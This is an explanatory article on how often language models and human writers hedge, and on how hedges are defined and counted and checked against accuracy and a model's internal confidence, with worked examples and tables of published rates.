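# Hedging in language model output: how it compares with human writing and whether it reflects real uncertainty

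## What are hedges, boosters and calibration?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary prose, and prose carries signals of how sure the writer is. Suppose someone asks a model when the Brooklyn Bridge opened. It could answer in any of these ways:

- The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883.
- The Brooklyn Bridge probably opened in 1883.
- The Brooklyn Bridge definitely opened in 1883.

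Each version gives the same correct date, but they differ in how far the reader should rely on it. A careful reader who sees "probably" checks the date before printing it in a guidebook, while few would bother after seeing "definitely". People usually take a bare statement of fact as a confident one, so the plain version isn't neutral either.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, like "probably". A booster, like "definitely", strengthens it. Both are epistemic markers, expressions of how sure the speaker is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, cites experiments in which confident speakers persuaded listeners at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Listeners' trust in speakers who had hedged held up better.

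A reader who gives a model's "probably" the same weight as a person's assumes that the word appears for similar reasons in both cases. That is far from obvious, and people themselves hedge for a mix of reasons.

### What linguists mean by a hedge

The term "hedge" entered linguistics through work on logic and at first had little to do with doubt. In *Hedges*, the journal version of a 1972 paper, Lakoff (1973) set out to analyse sentences that are true only to a degree. He drew on work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who had asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. The rankings were fairly consistent, with robins first, then eagles, chickens, penguins and, much lower, bats. Lakoff treated membership in a category as a number between 0 and 1, and a hedge as an operation on that number. By his own rough estimate, an American man of 5'9" is tall to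 degree 0.55 but very tall only to degree 0.2. "Sort of" raises the middling values and sharply lowers the highest ones, so "a chicken is sort of a bird" is more or less true, while "a robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin plainly is one.

Lakoff defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his list includes "very" and "really" as well as "roughly" and "somewhat". Many later writers kept only the softening words, but some didn't, so two studies that both report "hedges" may be counting different things.

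Lakoff's degrees of membership don't account for a speaker who is unsure what happened. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, constantly encountered such speakers while studying how doctors in a children's intensive-care unit talked to one another. *Hedging*, a guide to this literature from the European University Viadrina in Germany, explains their distinction between approximators and shields. An approximator changes the content of the claim, so "His feet were sort of blue" describes a different colour from "His feet were blue". A shield, such as "I think" in "I think his feet were blue", changes only the speaker's commitment to the claim. The two often appear together. Academic Writing Hub's *Textual Example* (2025), a teaching page from Oxford, quotes a paper in which a law student calls some results "somewhat less convincing" (an approximator)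 and then says that an assumption "may well be open to question" (a shield).

The linguist John Skelton objected that this division "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract". He has a point, since a doctor who says "sort of blue" may also be unsure what she saw. But the distinction is useful for grading answers. If a bridge opened close to 1880 but not in that year, "The bridge opened around 1880" is true, while "The bridge probably opened in 1880" gives the wrong year, even with the hedge.

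Both kinds of hedge can also appear when the speaker has no doubt. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) compared English with Tamil and with Tzeltal, a Mayan language, and argued that speakers everywhere work to protect "face", meaning a person's public self-image. Positive face is the need for approval, and negative face is the need to be free and independent. Hedges mostly protect negative face. "I wondered if you could possibly move your car" imposes less than "Move your car", even though the speaker is no less certain. A hedge can also protect the speaker's face, because a tentative claim is less embarrassing if it turns out to be wrong.

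Experiments give this account decent support, though one result is awkward for it. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from either insomnia or deafness soon. The two conditions were about equally common, but 60% thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. Those who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness put its probability at 74% on average, compared with 55% among those who thought the doctor was really unsure.

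Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance of something bad happening (a car breaking down or shares losing value). Participants picked a phrase from a list, then said why they had picked it. About 42% of the stated intentions were face-saving, meaning that the speaker wanted either to be tactful or to guard against being wrong. In the shares story, the groups were small but the gap between them was large. Of the 17 people guarding against being wrong, 8 chose a phrase that understated the risk, compared with 4 of the 71 who only wanted to inform.

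*Politeness and the communication of uncertainty* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants played a health specialist and wrote a letter about a diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. The letters to patients were longer and had more words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", but they did not have more explicit hedges. A plausible explanation is that people who can only choose a probability phrase have to use it to show tact, while people writing a whole letter can show tact in other ways. Chatbots write at length, so their output is more like the letters than like a single chosen phrase.

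*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) brings together earlier ideas about hedging in academic writing. It defines hedging as expressing either a lack of commitment to a claim or a desire not to express commitment categorically, so a writer who is sure but chooses to sound less sure is still hedging. Hyland gives hedges three functions. They make claims accurate, as when a writer says "X may cause Y" because the evidence doesn't establish that "X causes Y". They protect writers from the damage to their reputation when someone overturns a bold claim. They also show respect for readers, because "we suggest" leaves colleagues more room to disagree than a flat assertion does. *Writing without conviction?*, an analysis of 26 molecular biology articles, identifies the same three functions.

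A single hedge can do all of this at once. Suppose a scientist reviewing a colleague's paper writes, "The rise in the treated group may reflect the warmer summer." Nobody has tested the summer explanation, so "may" is accurate. It also leaves the reviewer less exposed if the explanation is wrong, and it sounds more like a suggestion and less like a verdict than "reflects" would. The sentence doesn't show which of these the reviewer intended, and Hyland warns that it is often impossible to find a single motive behind a hedge.

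Inferring certainty from a lack of hedges is just as unreliable as inferring uncertainty from their presence. A sociologist told Hyland in an interview, "even when I'm uncertain I want to be behind what I say".

Ulmer and colleagues add rank and stakes to the list of human motives for hedging. People hedge more when they address a manager, teacher or parent, and more when the consequences are serious. Models have no job or reputation to protect, but they learned to write from people who did. Ulmer and colleagues find that models lack the consistency of an individual person, who tends to use the same words for the same level of doubt. They gave six commercial models 250 trivia questions and changed only the roles in the prompt, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. Under a strict hierarchy the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in words and numbers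 together. How well their hedges matched wrong answers and their boosters matched right ones also varied widely between roles. The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are old by now, so the particular rates don't mean much, but the experiment still shows why nobody should read a hedge as a level of confidence without checking.

### Checking confidence against the facts

Calibration is how closely the confidence a speaker expresses matches how often their claims are correct. When a well-calibrated speaker makes claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are true. Calibration can only be judged over many claims, because a single claim is either right or wrong.

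Suppose a model answers ten questions, and suppose researchers decide that its "almost certainly" means 90% and its "probably" means 60%. (That conversion is a judgement call, since readers differ a lot on what such words mean.)

| Wording | Confidence | Answers | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "almost certainly" | 90% | 5 | 4 |
| "probably" | 60% | 5 | 2 |

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

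$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The "almost certainly" answers were 80% correct, a gap of 0.10. The "probably" answers were 40% correct, a gap of 0.20. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15, where 0 would be perfect.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. The example has four wrong answers and six right ones, which makes 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 12 pairs, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect signal would score 1.

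A model can easily do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If the researchers had read the two phrases as 80% and 40%, the ECE would drop to zero and the AUROC wouldn't change. If the model had instead attached "60%" to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help someone decide which answers to look up. AUROC is more practical for hedges because it needs only a ranking. Hedged answers can be ranked as riskier than unhedged ones without anyone deciding what percentage "probably" stands for.

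### Checking confidence against the model

Both measures compare a model's words with the facts. Researchers can also compare those words with the model's internal confidence, an estimate of how sure the model is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimated it by asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the original. Confidence is 1 if none did and 0.5 if half did. This method measures certainty only indirectly, through the stability of the answers.

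They then scored how decisive each claim sounded, meaning the probability that a reader would give it on the wording alone. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\big|$$

where $A_1$ to $A_N$ are the separate claims in the response. Agreement of this kind is faithful calibration, and truth does not enter into it.

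Suppose a model writes "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1885" and gives 1885 in all 20 repeats. The bridge opened in 1883, so the confident answer counts against the model's calibration, but it gets the top score for faithfulness because the wording matches the consistency of the repeats. If the model had written "It may have opened in 1885", the hedge would count in its favor when the answer was checked against the facts, but the faithfulness score would fall to around 0.5 because the repeats showed no uncertainty. An answer can also be correct but unfaithful, as when a model's repeats split evenly between 1883 and 1885 and it states 1883 without a hedge.

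Under the plain average, a model that never hedges and is nearly always sure will score close to 1 without adjusting its wording to anything. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight, which lowers the score of a model that is always decisive to 0.5. *MetaFaith* (2025) adopted the same formula for single responses, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the banded version. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most research on calibration still tests only against the facts. Misstating confidence and being confident about something false need different fixes. A model that is sure and wrong has a problem with what it knows, and better wording won't fix that unless something first makes the model less sure.

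### Where a model's wording comes from

Several stages of training shape how a model words its answers. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests paired with suitable answers. Developers then ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce the preferred kind. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A hedge could come from any of these stages, and it may or may not reflect low confidence.

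That leaves three separate questions: how often models hedge, whether the hedges are accurate, and what prompts them. A model could hedge twice as often as a newspaper and still hedge only doubtful claims. It could also hedge mostly on wrong answers because hard questions tend to come from fields where human authors write cautiously. Those hedges would be useful to the reader but would not reflect the model's own uncertainty.

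## How are hedges counted?

The hedging rate a study reports for models or people depends heavily on how the researchers decide what counts as a hedge. A computer can count words like "may", but in "you may sit down" the word expresses permission, not doubt. A word count also misses "I wouldn't bet on it", which expresses doubt without any of the usual hedging words.

### From a word list to a rate

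The usual procedure starts with a list of hedges. A program finds every place where a listed word appears, and the researchers remove false matches, either by reading them or by writing rules about the surrounding words. Long texts contain more hedges than short ones, so the researchers divide by length:

$$\text{hedges per 1,000 words} = \frac{\text{number of hedges}}{\text{number of words}} \times 1000$$

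Ideally, people also mark the hedges in a sample of the texts, to see whether the program finds the same ones.

Removing false matches can change the result a lot. Take this invented passage:

> Visitors may take photographs inside the old mill. The tour is about the fire of 1871. People could see the flames from the harbour. The surviving records do not clearly show how it started. A lamp may have fallen over while the men were loading dry grain into a cart.

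Suppose the list counts "may", "could" and "about" as hedges and "clearly" as a booster. The passage has 50 words, so each hedge adds 20 to the rate per 1,000 words.

| Rule | What counts as a hedge | Count | Per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw list | "may" (twice), "about", "could" | 4 | 80 |
| List with false matches removed | "may" in "may have fallen" | 1 | 20 |
| Judging whole sentences | the last two sentences | 2 | 40 |

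The "may" in the opening sentence expresses permission, and "could" describes what people were able to see. "About" is a preposition here, though it would be a hedge in "about fifty people". The only actual hedge is the one about the lamp.

The raw list also matches "clearly" as a booster in a sentence about how unclear the records are. A negation rule can discard that match, but then the sentence counts as neutral. Someone reading whole sentences would probably mark it as doubtful, which is why the last row is higher than the one above it. A strict reader could object that the sentence makes a firm claim about the records.

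Dividing hedge counts by length also causes problems when texts are short. Suppose a model gives a 10-word answer with one hedge and a 990-word answer with nine. Together, they have 10 hedges in 1,000 words. But if researchers calculate a rate for each answer and average the two, they get about 55 per 1,000, because the short answer counts as much as the long one.

### Word lists in use

Hyland's 2005 book *Metadiscourse* includes a list of hedges that many later studies borrow. The list is broad, with "may", "could" and "about" but also "would", "should", "often" and verbs such as "suggest" and "claim". Using it without checking each match would give the mill passage the raw count of four. Hyland made the list for academic writing, where "may" seldom gives permission, so it needs more care elsewhere.

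Word lists can count words that aren't hedges in context, such as "should". *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) merged several lists from earlier work and used simple grammatical rules to remove false matches in arguments from debate events and an online forum. One of its examples, an argument against compulsory flu vaccination, gets a high score of 0.12 hedges per token (roughly, per word). The hedges counted include the "should" in "I should have a right to decide", where the writer isn't being tentative.

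A shorter list avoids some of this. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and explain their verdicts. Their list of hedges contained only "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and the forms of "seem" and "appear". They left out "would" and "should", which usually express hypotheticals or obligations, and "however" and "although", which organise the text.

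Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested and rejected "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which sound mild and might well appear in a broad list of hedges. They read 200 random examples and found no true hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable". The words were common enough (1.6 to 4.3 per 1,000 words) that counting them as hedges would have distorted the results.

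To handle negation, the program ignores any match that has a word like "not" or "never" among the three words before it. This excludes "not clearly", but the program would still count the "clearly" in "do not, in my view, clearly show", where "not" is four words back. The short list still doesn't distinguish permission from possibility. It would find three hedges in the mill passage, or 60 per 1,000 words, because both uses of "may" and the "could" match.

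The final score in this study is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, per 100 words. This works as a summary of tone, but it doesn't show how often a model hedges, because an explanation with five boosters and five hedges gets the same score as one with neither.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, kept different kinds of qualification apart. Nine models defended their answers to moral dilemmas against critical questions, and two judge models graded the defences. The researchers then counted words in four separate bands:

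- **Epistemic modals**, such as "might", "may", "could" and "perhaps"
- **First-person doubt**, such as "I think" and "unclear"
- **Contrastive connectives**, such as "however" and "although"
- **Frequency and scope**, such as "usually" and "to some extent"

Counting each type of word separately revealed different patterns. Defences that gave weak reasons had 13.4 epistemic modals per 1,000 words, compared with 8.8 in the others. Frequency and scope words didn't differ between the two groups. Contrastive connectives were slightly more common in defences with weak reasons, but less common in defences that failed to deal with the questions as a whole. A writer can use "however" to back away from a claim or to address an objection, and a single total would have mixed the two uses.

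Henselmans and colleagues call their modal rate an upper bound on epistemic hedging, since it counts "may" for permission and "could" for ability. This probably has little effect on their own comparison, because there is no obvious reason for a weak defence to contain more permissions than a strong one. It would matter more in a comparison of chatbot answers with museum rules, for example. The rate is an upper bound only for the words on the list. "Probably" and "likely" are in none of the four bands, so a text could use them often and still have a rate of zero.

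At the other extreme, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines two earlier lists into one of 536 terms to study how clinicians edit notes drafted by AI. Three reviewers labelled each term by its effect on certainty. Only 386 of the terms express uncertainty. Another 46 express certainty, such as "definitely" and "always", and 104 are neutral, such as "conclusion".

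In the list, 28% of the "hedging terms" aren't hedges in the sense used here. They include "or" and "if", which are common in any kind of writing. More matches could mean that a note had become more certain, or only that it listed more alternatives. Zhou and colleagues therefore also scored the direction of each edit, which is a better guide to doubt than the count.

Hedging rates from different lists are hard to compare, even when the units look the same. To compare models with people, researchers should apply the same list and counting rules to both kinds of text.

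### Do human annotators agree?

Human readers are the usual standard for checking a program, but they don't always agree with one another. Plain percentages make agreement look better than it is, because most sentences contain no hedge and two annotators will agree on those easily. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 out of 100 sentences as hedged, but only 5 are the same. They also agree on 85 unhedged sentences, so they agree on 90% in total. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is a fairer measure than 90% because they agree on only half of the hedges each one marks.

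Annotators can agree much more closely when they have detailed rules. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) used 63 spoken retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon, told from memory by people who had watched it. The first author marked the hedges, and a trained assistant independently coded 10% of the material. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.985.

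The hedges they marked look very different from those on the short lists above. They include "like" when it isn't a comparison ("he like went over"), "just" when it doesn't mean "only", vague endings such as "or something", and invented adjectives such as "circley". Of the examples in the coding scheme, only "maybe" is on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list. A list made for written explanations would miss most of the hedging in these stories.

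Even with near-perfect agreement, the human labels contained errors, which the researchers found and corrected when they later looked at where language models disagreed with the labels. Kappa measures how consistently two people applied the rules, so a high score doesn't establish that the rules were right.

Agreement was lower in other projects. Zhou and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.72 on a version of kappa for three or more people, but they labelled terms without seeing them in a sentence. In *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) asked two annotators to label a model's tutoring messages as hedged or not. The annotators' agreement exceeded 0.7 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

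Hedges are hard to count partly because the same words can be a hedge in one context and not in another. Paige and colleagues point out that "I think it's a little odd" often contains a hedge, but may not if someone has just asked "So what do you think?" Stress can also change the meaning in speech. A program that matches words can't distinguish "*I* think he'll win!", which declares support, from "I *think* he'll win?", which is a guess.

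The size of the unit also affects the result. Abulimiti and colleagues used conversations in which teenagers tutored each other in algebra. They merged the original clause labels into labels for whole turns, so a long turn with one hedged clause counted as hedged. About 14% of the turns contained a hedge, compared with 26% of the lines in the Roadrunner stories. Some of that gap may come from counting turns rather than lines.

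### Detectors that learn from examples

Researchers can train a program on texts in which people have marked the hedges, instead of writing rules. Much of the early work used BioScope, a collection of biomedical texts labeled for uncertainty. According to *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling* (2018), 19.44% of the sentences in BioScope's research papers contain a hedge.

BioScope became part of CoNLL-2010, a competition in which teams built programs to detect uncertainty. One task was to decide whether a sentence contained uncertainty. A harder task was to find the exact words that expressed it and their scope, the part of the sentence that the uncertainty covers.

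It is easy to overlook which part of an answer a hedge covers, but this matters for judging the answer. In "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, possibly in May", the hedge covers only the month. A word count would treat the whole answer as hedged. Using that count to test whether hedged answers are wrong more often would mean checking doubt about the month against the accuracy of the year.

The competition also used Wikipedia articles with labels for "weasel words". *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) gives the example "It has been claimed that", which makes it impossible to check who made the claim. This evasion is different from the caution of a scientist's "may", and a program trained on both kinds of text learns a mixture of the two.

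Researchers usually score detectors with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the detector's hedges that are real, and recall is the share of real hedges that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy would be misleading here. In the tutoring conversations, a program that never found a hedge would be right about 86% of the time.

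*You should probably read this* (2024) gives the best F1 on the Wikipedia text in 2010 as 60.2 out of 100, from a program that relied mostly on which words were present. A later neural network reached 67.52. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers can fine-tune (train further on a particular task), then beat earlier networks on BioScope.

The Roadrunner study compared a fine-tuned BERT with two much larger models that received only instructions and a few examples.

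| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.883 | 0.934 | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o, three examples | 0.613 | 0.848 | 0.712 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, three examples | 0.518 | 0.799 | 0.628 |

GPT-4o found most of the hedges but also marked many words that weren't hedges. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of hedges a detector reports for every real one. For GPT-4o this is about 1.38, so its estimate of the hedging rate would be about 38% too high. BERT's would be about 6% too high.

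The comparison was unequal because BERT trained on 80% of the stories, with thousands of decisions about words like "just" and "like", while GPT-4o was given three examples. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn a particular coding scheme, and weaker evidence that large models don't understand hedging.

GPT-4o is also long out of date, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the test with newer models. These may well close the gap, especially with the full coding rules in the prompt. Until someone tests this, a study that uses a current model to count hedges should check the model against human labels on the study's own texts.

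### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a language model, called an LLM judge, for an overall impression instead of a count. For example, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used Llama 4 Maverick to estimate the probability, from 0 to 100, that the speaker assigned to each statement. The judge gave "almost certain" higher values than "unlikely", as it should. This measure is similar to the decisiveness score that Yona and colleagues used, and it suits studies of calibration. It doesn't quite measure hedging, because someone who calls a claim "almost certainly false" gives it a very low probability without hedging.

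In another design, the judge rates hedging from 1 to 5. This scale comes from a test of political even-handedness by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test checks whether a model treats two requests on the same political topic alike when one is from the left and the other from the right. When Anthropic released the test in November 2025, it acknowledged that there was no agreed definition of political bias (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

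One part of the test, "opposing perspectives", measures how far a response acknowledges counterarguments. Anthropic describes a 1 as a clear and direct argument and a 5 as a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic also ran GPT-5 as a grader on 250 prompts, and the two models' judgments of even-handedness sometimes differed.

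*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, uses the same scale and prints most of the judge's instructions. The judge must look for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. A response with one minor caveat gets a 2, and one with several caveats but a clear position gets a 3.

That is much broader than hedge words. Consider two invented answers about cigarette taxes:

- "Higher cigarette taxes reduce smoking. Opponents object that they fall hardest on the poor, and the opponents are right."
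- "Higher cigarette taxes probably reduce smoking, and they may save lives."

The answer that mentions opponents has no hedge words, but it includes an opposing argument, so a judge following the instructions should rate it above 1. The other answer has two hedges in 11 words, a rate of 182 per 1,000, but no counterargument or caveat, so a judge could easily rate it lower. A high rating may reflect a model's uncertainty about its claims or just thorough coverage of a debate. The rating also doesn't show whether the caveats are grounded, which requires checking them against the source material.

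*Jagged Judges* tested how stable such ratings are. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, rated 100 responses to political prompts, both on the 1-to-5 scale and as simply "hedged" or "not hedged". The researchers then repeated the question or challenged the answer for up to ten turns. The table gives the share of judgements that changed.

| Test | 1-to-5 rating | Hedged or not |
| --- | --- | --- |
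| Same question again | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Random text added to the instructions | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 12.9% | 11.9% |
| Three invented reviewers disagree | 31.6% | 54.0% |
| Another model argues back | 71.9% | 64.0% |

Asking the same question again made almost no difference. This is partly because a rating generally has to move by at least two points to count as a change, so a judge that wavered between 3 and 4 would look steady. But the two-way choice has no such allowance, and it barely changed either.

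That is reassuring for most research, because a judge usually rates a response once, without being challenged. The changes judges made under pressure cast more doubt on what the ratings mean. When judges chose between "hedged" and "not hedged", 87.5% of their changes were towards "hedged". On the 1-to-5 scale, about 72% were towards less hedging. The researchers suspect that the scales are partly responsible, since a rating can move down in small steps while a two-way choice can only switch to the other answer.

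The models also differed widely in how often they kept their 1-to-5 hedging ratings under pressure. Averaged over the different kinds of pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its ratings and GPT-5 kept 24%. These were hard cases, because the prompts were chosen so that hedging was a reasonable response. The study had no human ratings for comparison, so it can't show whether the models' original ratings were right. A consistent method can still be wrong, as when a raw word list counts every "may" as a hedge, even when the word gives permission.

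## How much do people hedge in different kinds of writing?

People hedge at different rates in different kinds of writing, so there is no single human rate to compare with a model's. In research articles, marketing scholars hedge more than twice as often as mechanical engineers. Rates also differ between articles and textbooks, between sections of the same paper, and between decades. Whether a model appears to hedge more or less than people can therefore depend on which human texts researchers choose for the comparison.

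### Research articles

In *Disciplines and Discourses*, Hyland counted hedges and boosters in 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines. A program searched for 320 words and phrases, some of which marked other features, such as questions and "we". Hyland then examined every match in context, and a colleague independently checked a sample.

| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
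| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 |
| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Electronic engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| All eight | 14.5 | 5.8 |

Hyland attributes the gap to how much writers can take for granted. Physicists who work on the same problem share methods and background, so they can state a result with little comment. Researchers who study people have less control over their variables and fewer agreed grounds for accepting a claim, so they leave more room for other interpretations. Philosophers use the most boosters and nearly the most hedges, so a discipline that hedges a lot doesn't necessarily use few boosters.

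An earlier table by Hyland, based on 56 articles, has the same hedging rates for five of the eight disciplines, but the rates for the two engineering fields are reversed. Two separate counts are unlikely to match to the decimal place, so the tables probably share data, and one probably has the engineering fields swapped.

Other studies better support the overall pattern. In *A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles*, Takimoto also covered eight disciplines and found many hedges in philosophy and few in the natural sciences. Gutehrlé, Ningrum and Kauppinen used a rule-based program to find expressions of uncertainty in 31,849 articles from 16 disciplines, and found that they were more common in the social sciences and humanities.

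The exact rates are less certain. Hyland found that hedging made up more than 20 of every 1,000 words in 26 cell and molecular biology articles, compared with 13.6 per 1,000 for biology in the table. The two figures come from different articles, and the higher one may count every word of a longer hedge such as "it seems likely that".

How much writers hedge depends on the purpose of a text as well as its subject. When Hyland compared research articles with university textbooks in the same three disciplines, hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. Textbook writers mostly present claims that their field already accepts, while article writers have to persuade experts who may object. A chatbot explaining how cells make proteins has the same purpose as a textbook, so its hedging should be compared with that of textbooks rather than research articles.

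### Abstracts and full papers

Authors don't always express the same confidence throughout a paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The ratings measured how strongly each article stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. It was strongest in the abstract for some journals, such as *Healthcare*, and in the conclusion for others. In the social science and humanities journals, the three sections had similar ratings.

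These ratings are a model's impressions rather than counts of hedges. Thelwall deliberately didn't compare them with human judgements, because the aim was to find out how confident a model would rate a finding from the abstract alone. The model also rated all three sections in one response, with the whole article as input, so its ratings may partly reflect which section it was rating as well as the wording. All eight journals come from one publisher, MDPI.

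Still, the result fits a count Thelwall cites from Spanish business journals, where hedges were more common in introductions and discussions than in methods and conclusions. Researchers should therefore compare a model's one-paragraph summary of a study with human abstracts, because next to full papers it could look overconfident just because it is a summary.

### Changes over time

Human norms also go out of date, even within a single journal. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) found that hedging fell significantly in the full texts of research articles in *Science* from 1997 to 2021. OncoDaily (2024) reports that, across more than 2,600 articles, the rate for about 50 terms, including "could" and "appear to", fell by 42%, from 11.6 to 6.7 per 1,000 words.

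Yao and colleagues suggest that authors now leave out doubt to promote their work, citing a correlation between the fall in hedges and a rise in positive language. This is weak evidence, because any two things that changed steadily over the same 25 years will correlate. The rate could also have fallen because *Science* published more papers from fields that hedge less, even if no one changed how they write.

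That can't be the whole explanation, because the decline also appears within disciplines. Yang and Guo, in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted hedges and boosters in 240 articles from 1960, 1990 and 2020. Use of these markers fell in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. According to Bas, in *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing*, hedges made up almost 1 in 100 words in medical abstracts in the 1950s, and their frequency has nearly halved since.

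These declines began long before anyone could use a chatbot to write a paper, which makes more recent declines harder to interpret. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning papers as language models came into use. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. *SciZoom* argues that a change in research norms should have made assertive words more common at the same time. But Yang and Guo found that hedges and boosters both declined over a period when models can't have been responsible, so some of the recent fall could easily be the old trend continuing.

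### News and conversation

Evidence is mixed on whether journalists hedge less than scientists when writing about science. Hyland cites earlier work in which popular science articles contained fewer hedged claims than research papers, but later evidence points the other way. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, annotators marked 28% of sentences in popular articles as uncertain, compared with 20% in scientific ones, though the samples had only 78 and 75 sentences and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The University of Michigan's information school (UMSI, 2022) reports a much larger study in which journalists tended to temper scientific claims more than exaggerate them. Both results concern science coverage, so they don't establish how much journalists hedge in other reporting, such as on football or elections.

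In conversation, people use different hedges. *This is kind of / sort of interesting* cites a 40-million-word collection of English in which "kind of" and "sort of" were more frequent in conversation than in academic prose. Two word lists can therefore disagree about which setting has more hedges. Consider two invented sentences:

- "It was kind of late, maybe eleven."
- "These results suggest that poor sleep may affect memory."

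The spoken sentence contains no hedges from the ten-word list in *SciZoom*, and the written one contains two. On the linguist Douglas Biber's list of hedges, which includes "maybe", "almost" and "kind of", the spoken sentence has two and the written one has none. Academic writing would therefore appear to hedge clearly more than speech if measured with the first list, and clearly less if measured with the second.

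The table lists published rates of human hedging and what each rate counts. The last two rows come from the stories and tutoring sessions described earlier.

| Texts | What counts as a hedge | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research articles, eight disciplines | Hyland's search list, every match checked | 14.5 per 1,000 words |
| *Science* articles, 2021 | About 50 terms | 6.7 per 1,000 words |
| Machine-learning papers, later group | Ten words | 1.45 per 1,000 words |
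| Popular articles | Whole sentences marked by people | 28% of sentences |
| Wikipedia articles | Labels for uncertainty, including "weasel words" | 23% of sentences |
| Spoken retellings of a cartoon | Hand-marked hedges, including "like" and "just" | 26% of lines |
| Algebra tutoring | Hand-marked hedges | 14% of turns |

Because the lists and units differ, the table doesn't show that the authors Hyland studied hedge ten times as often as machine-learning researchers.

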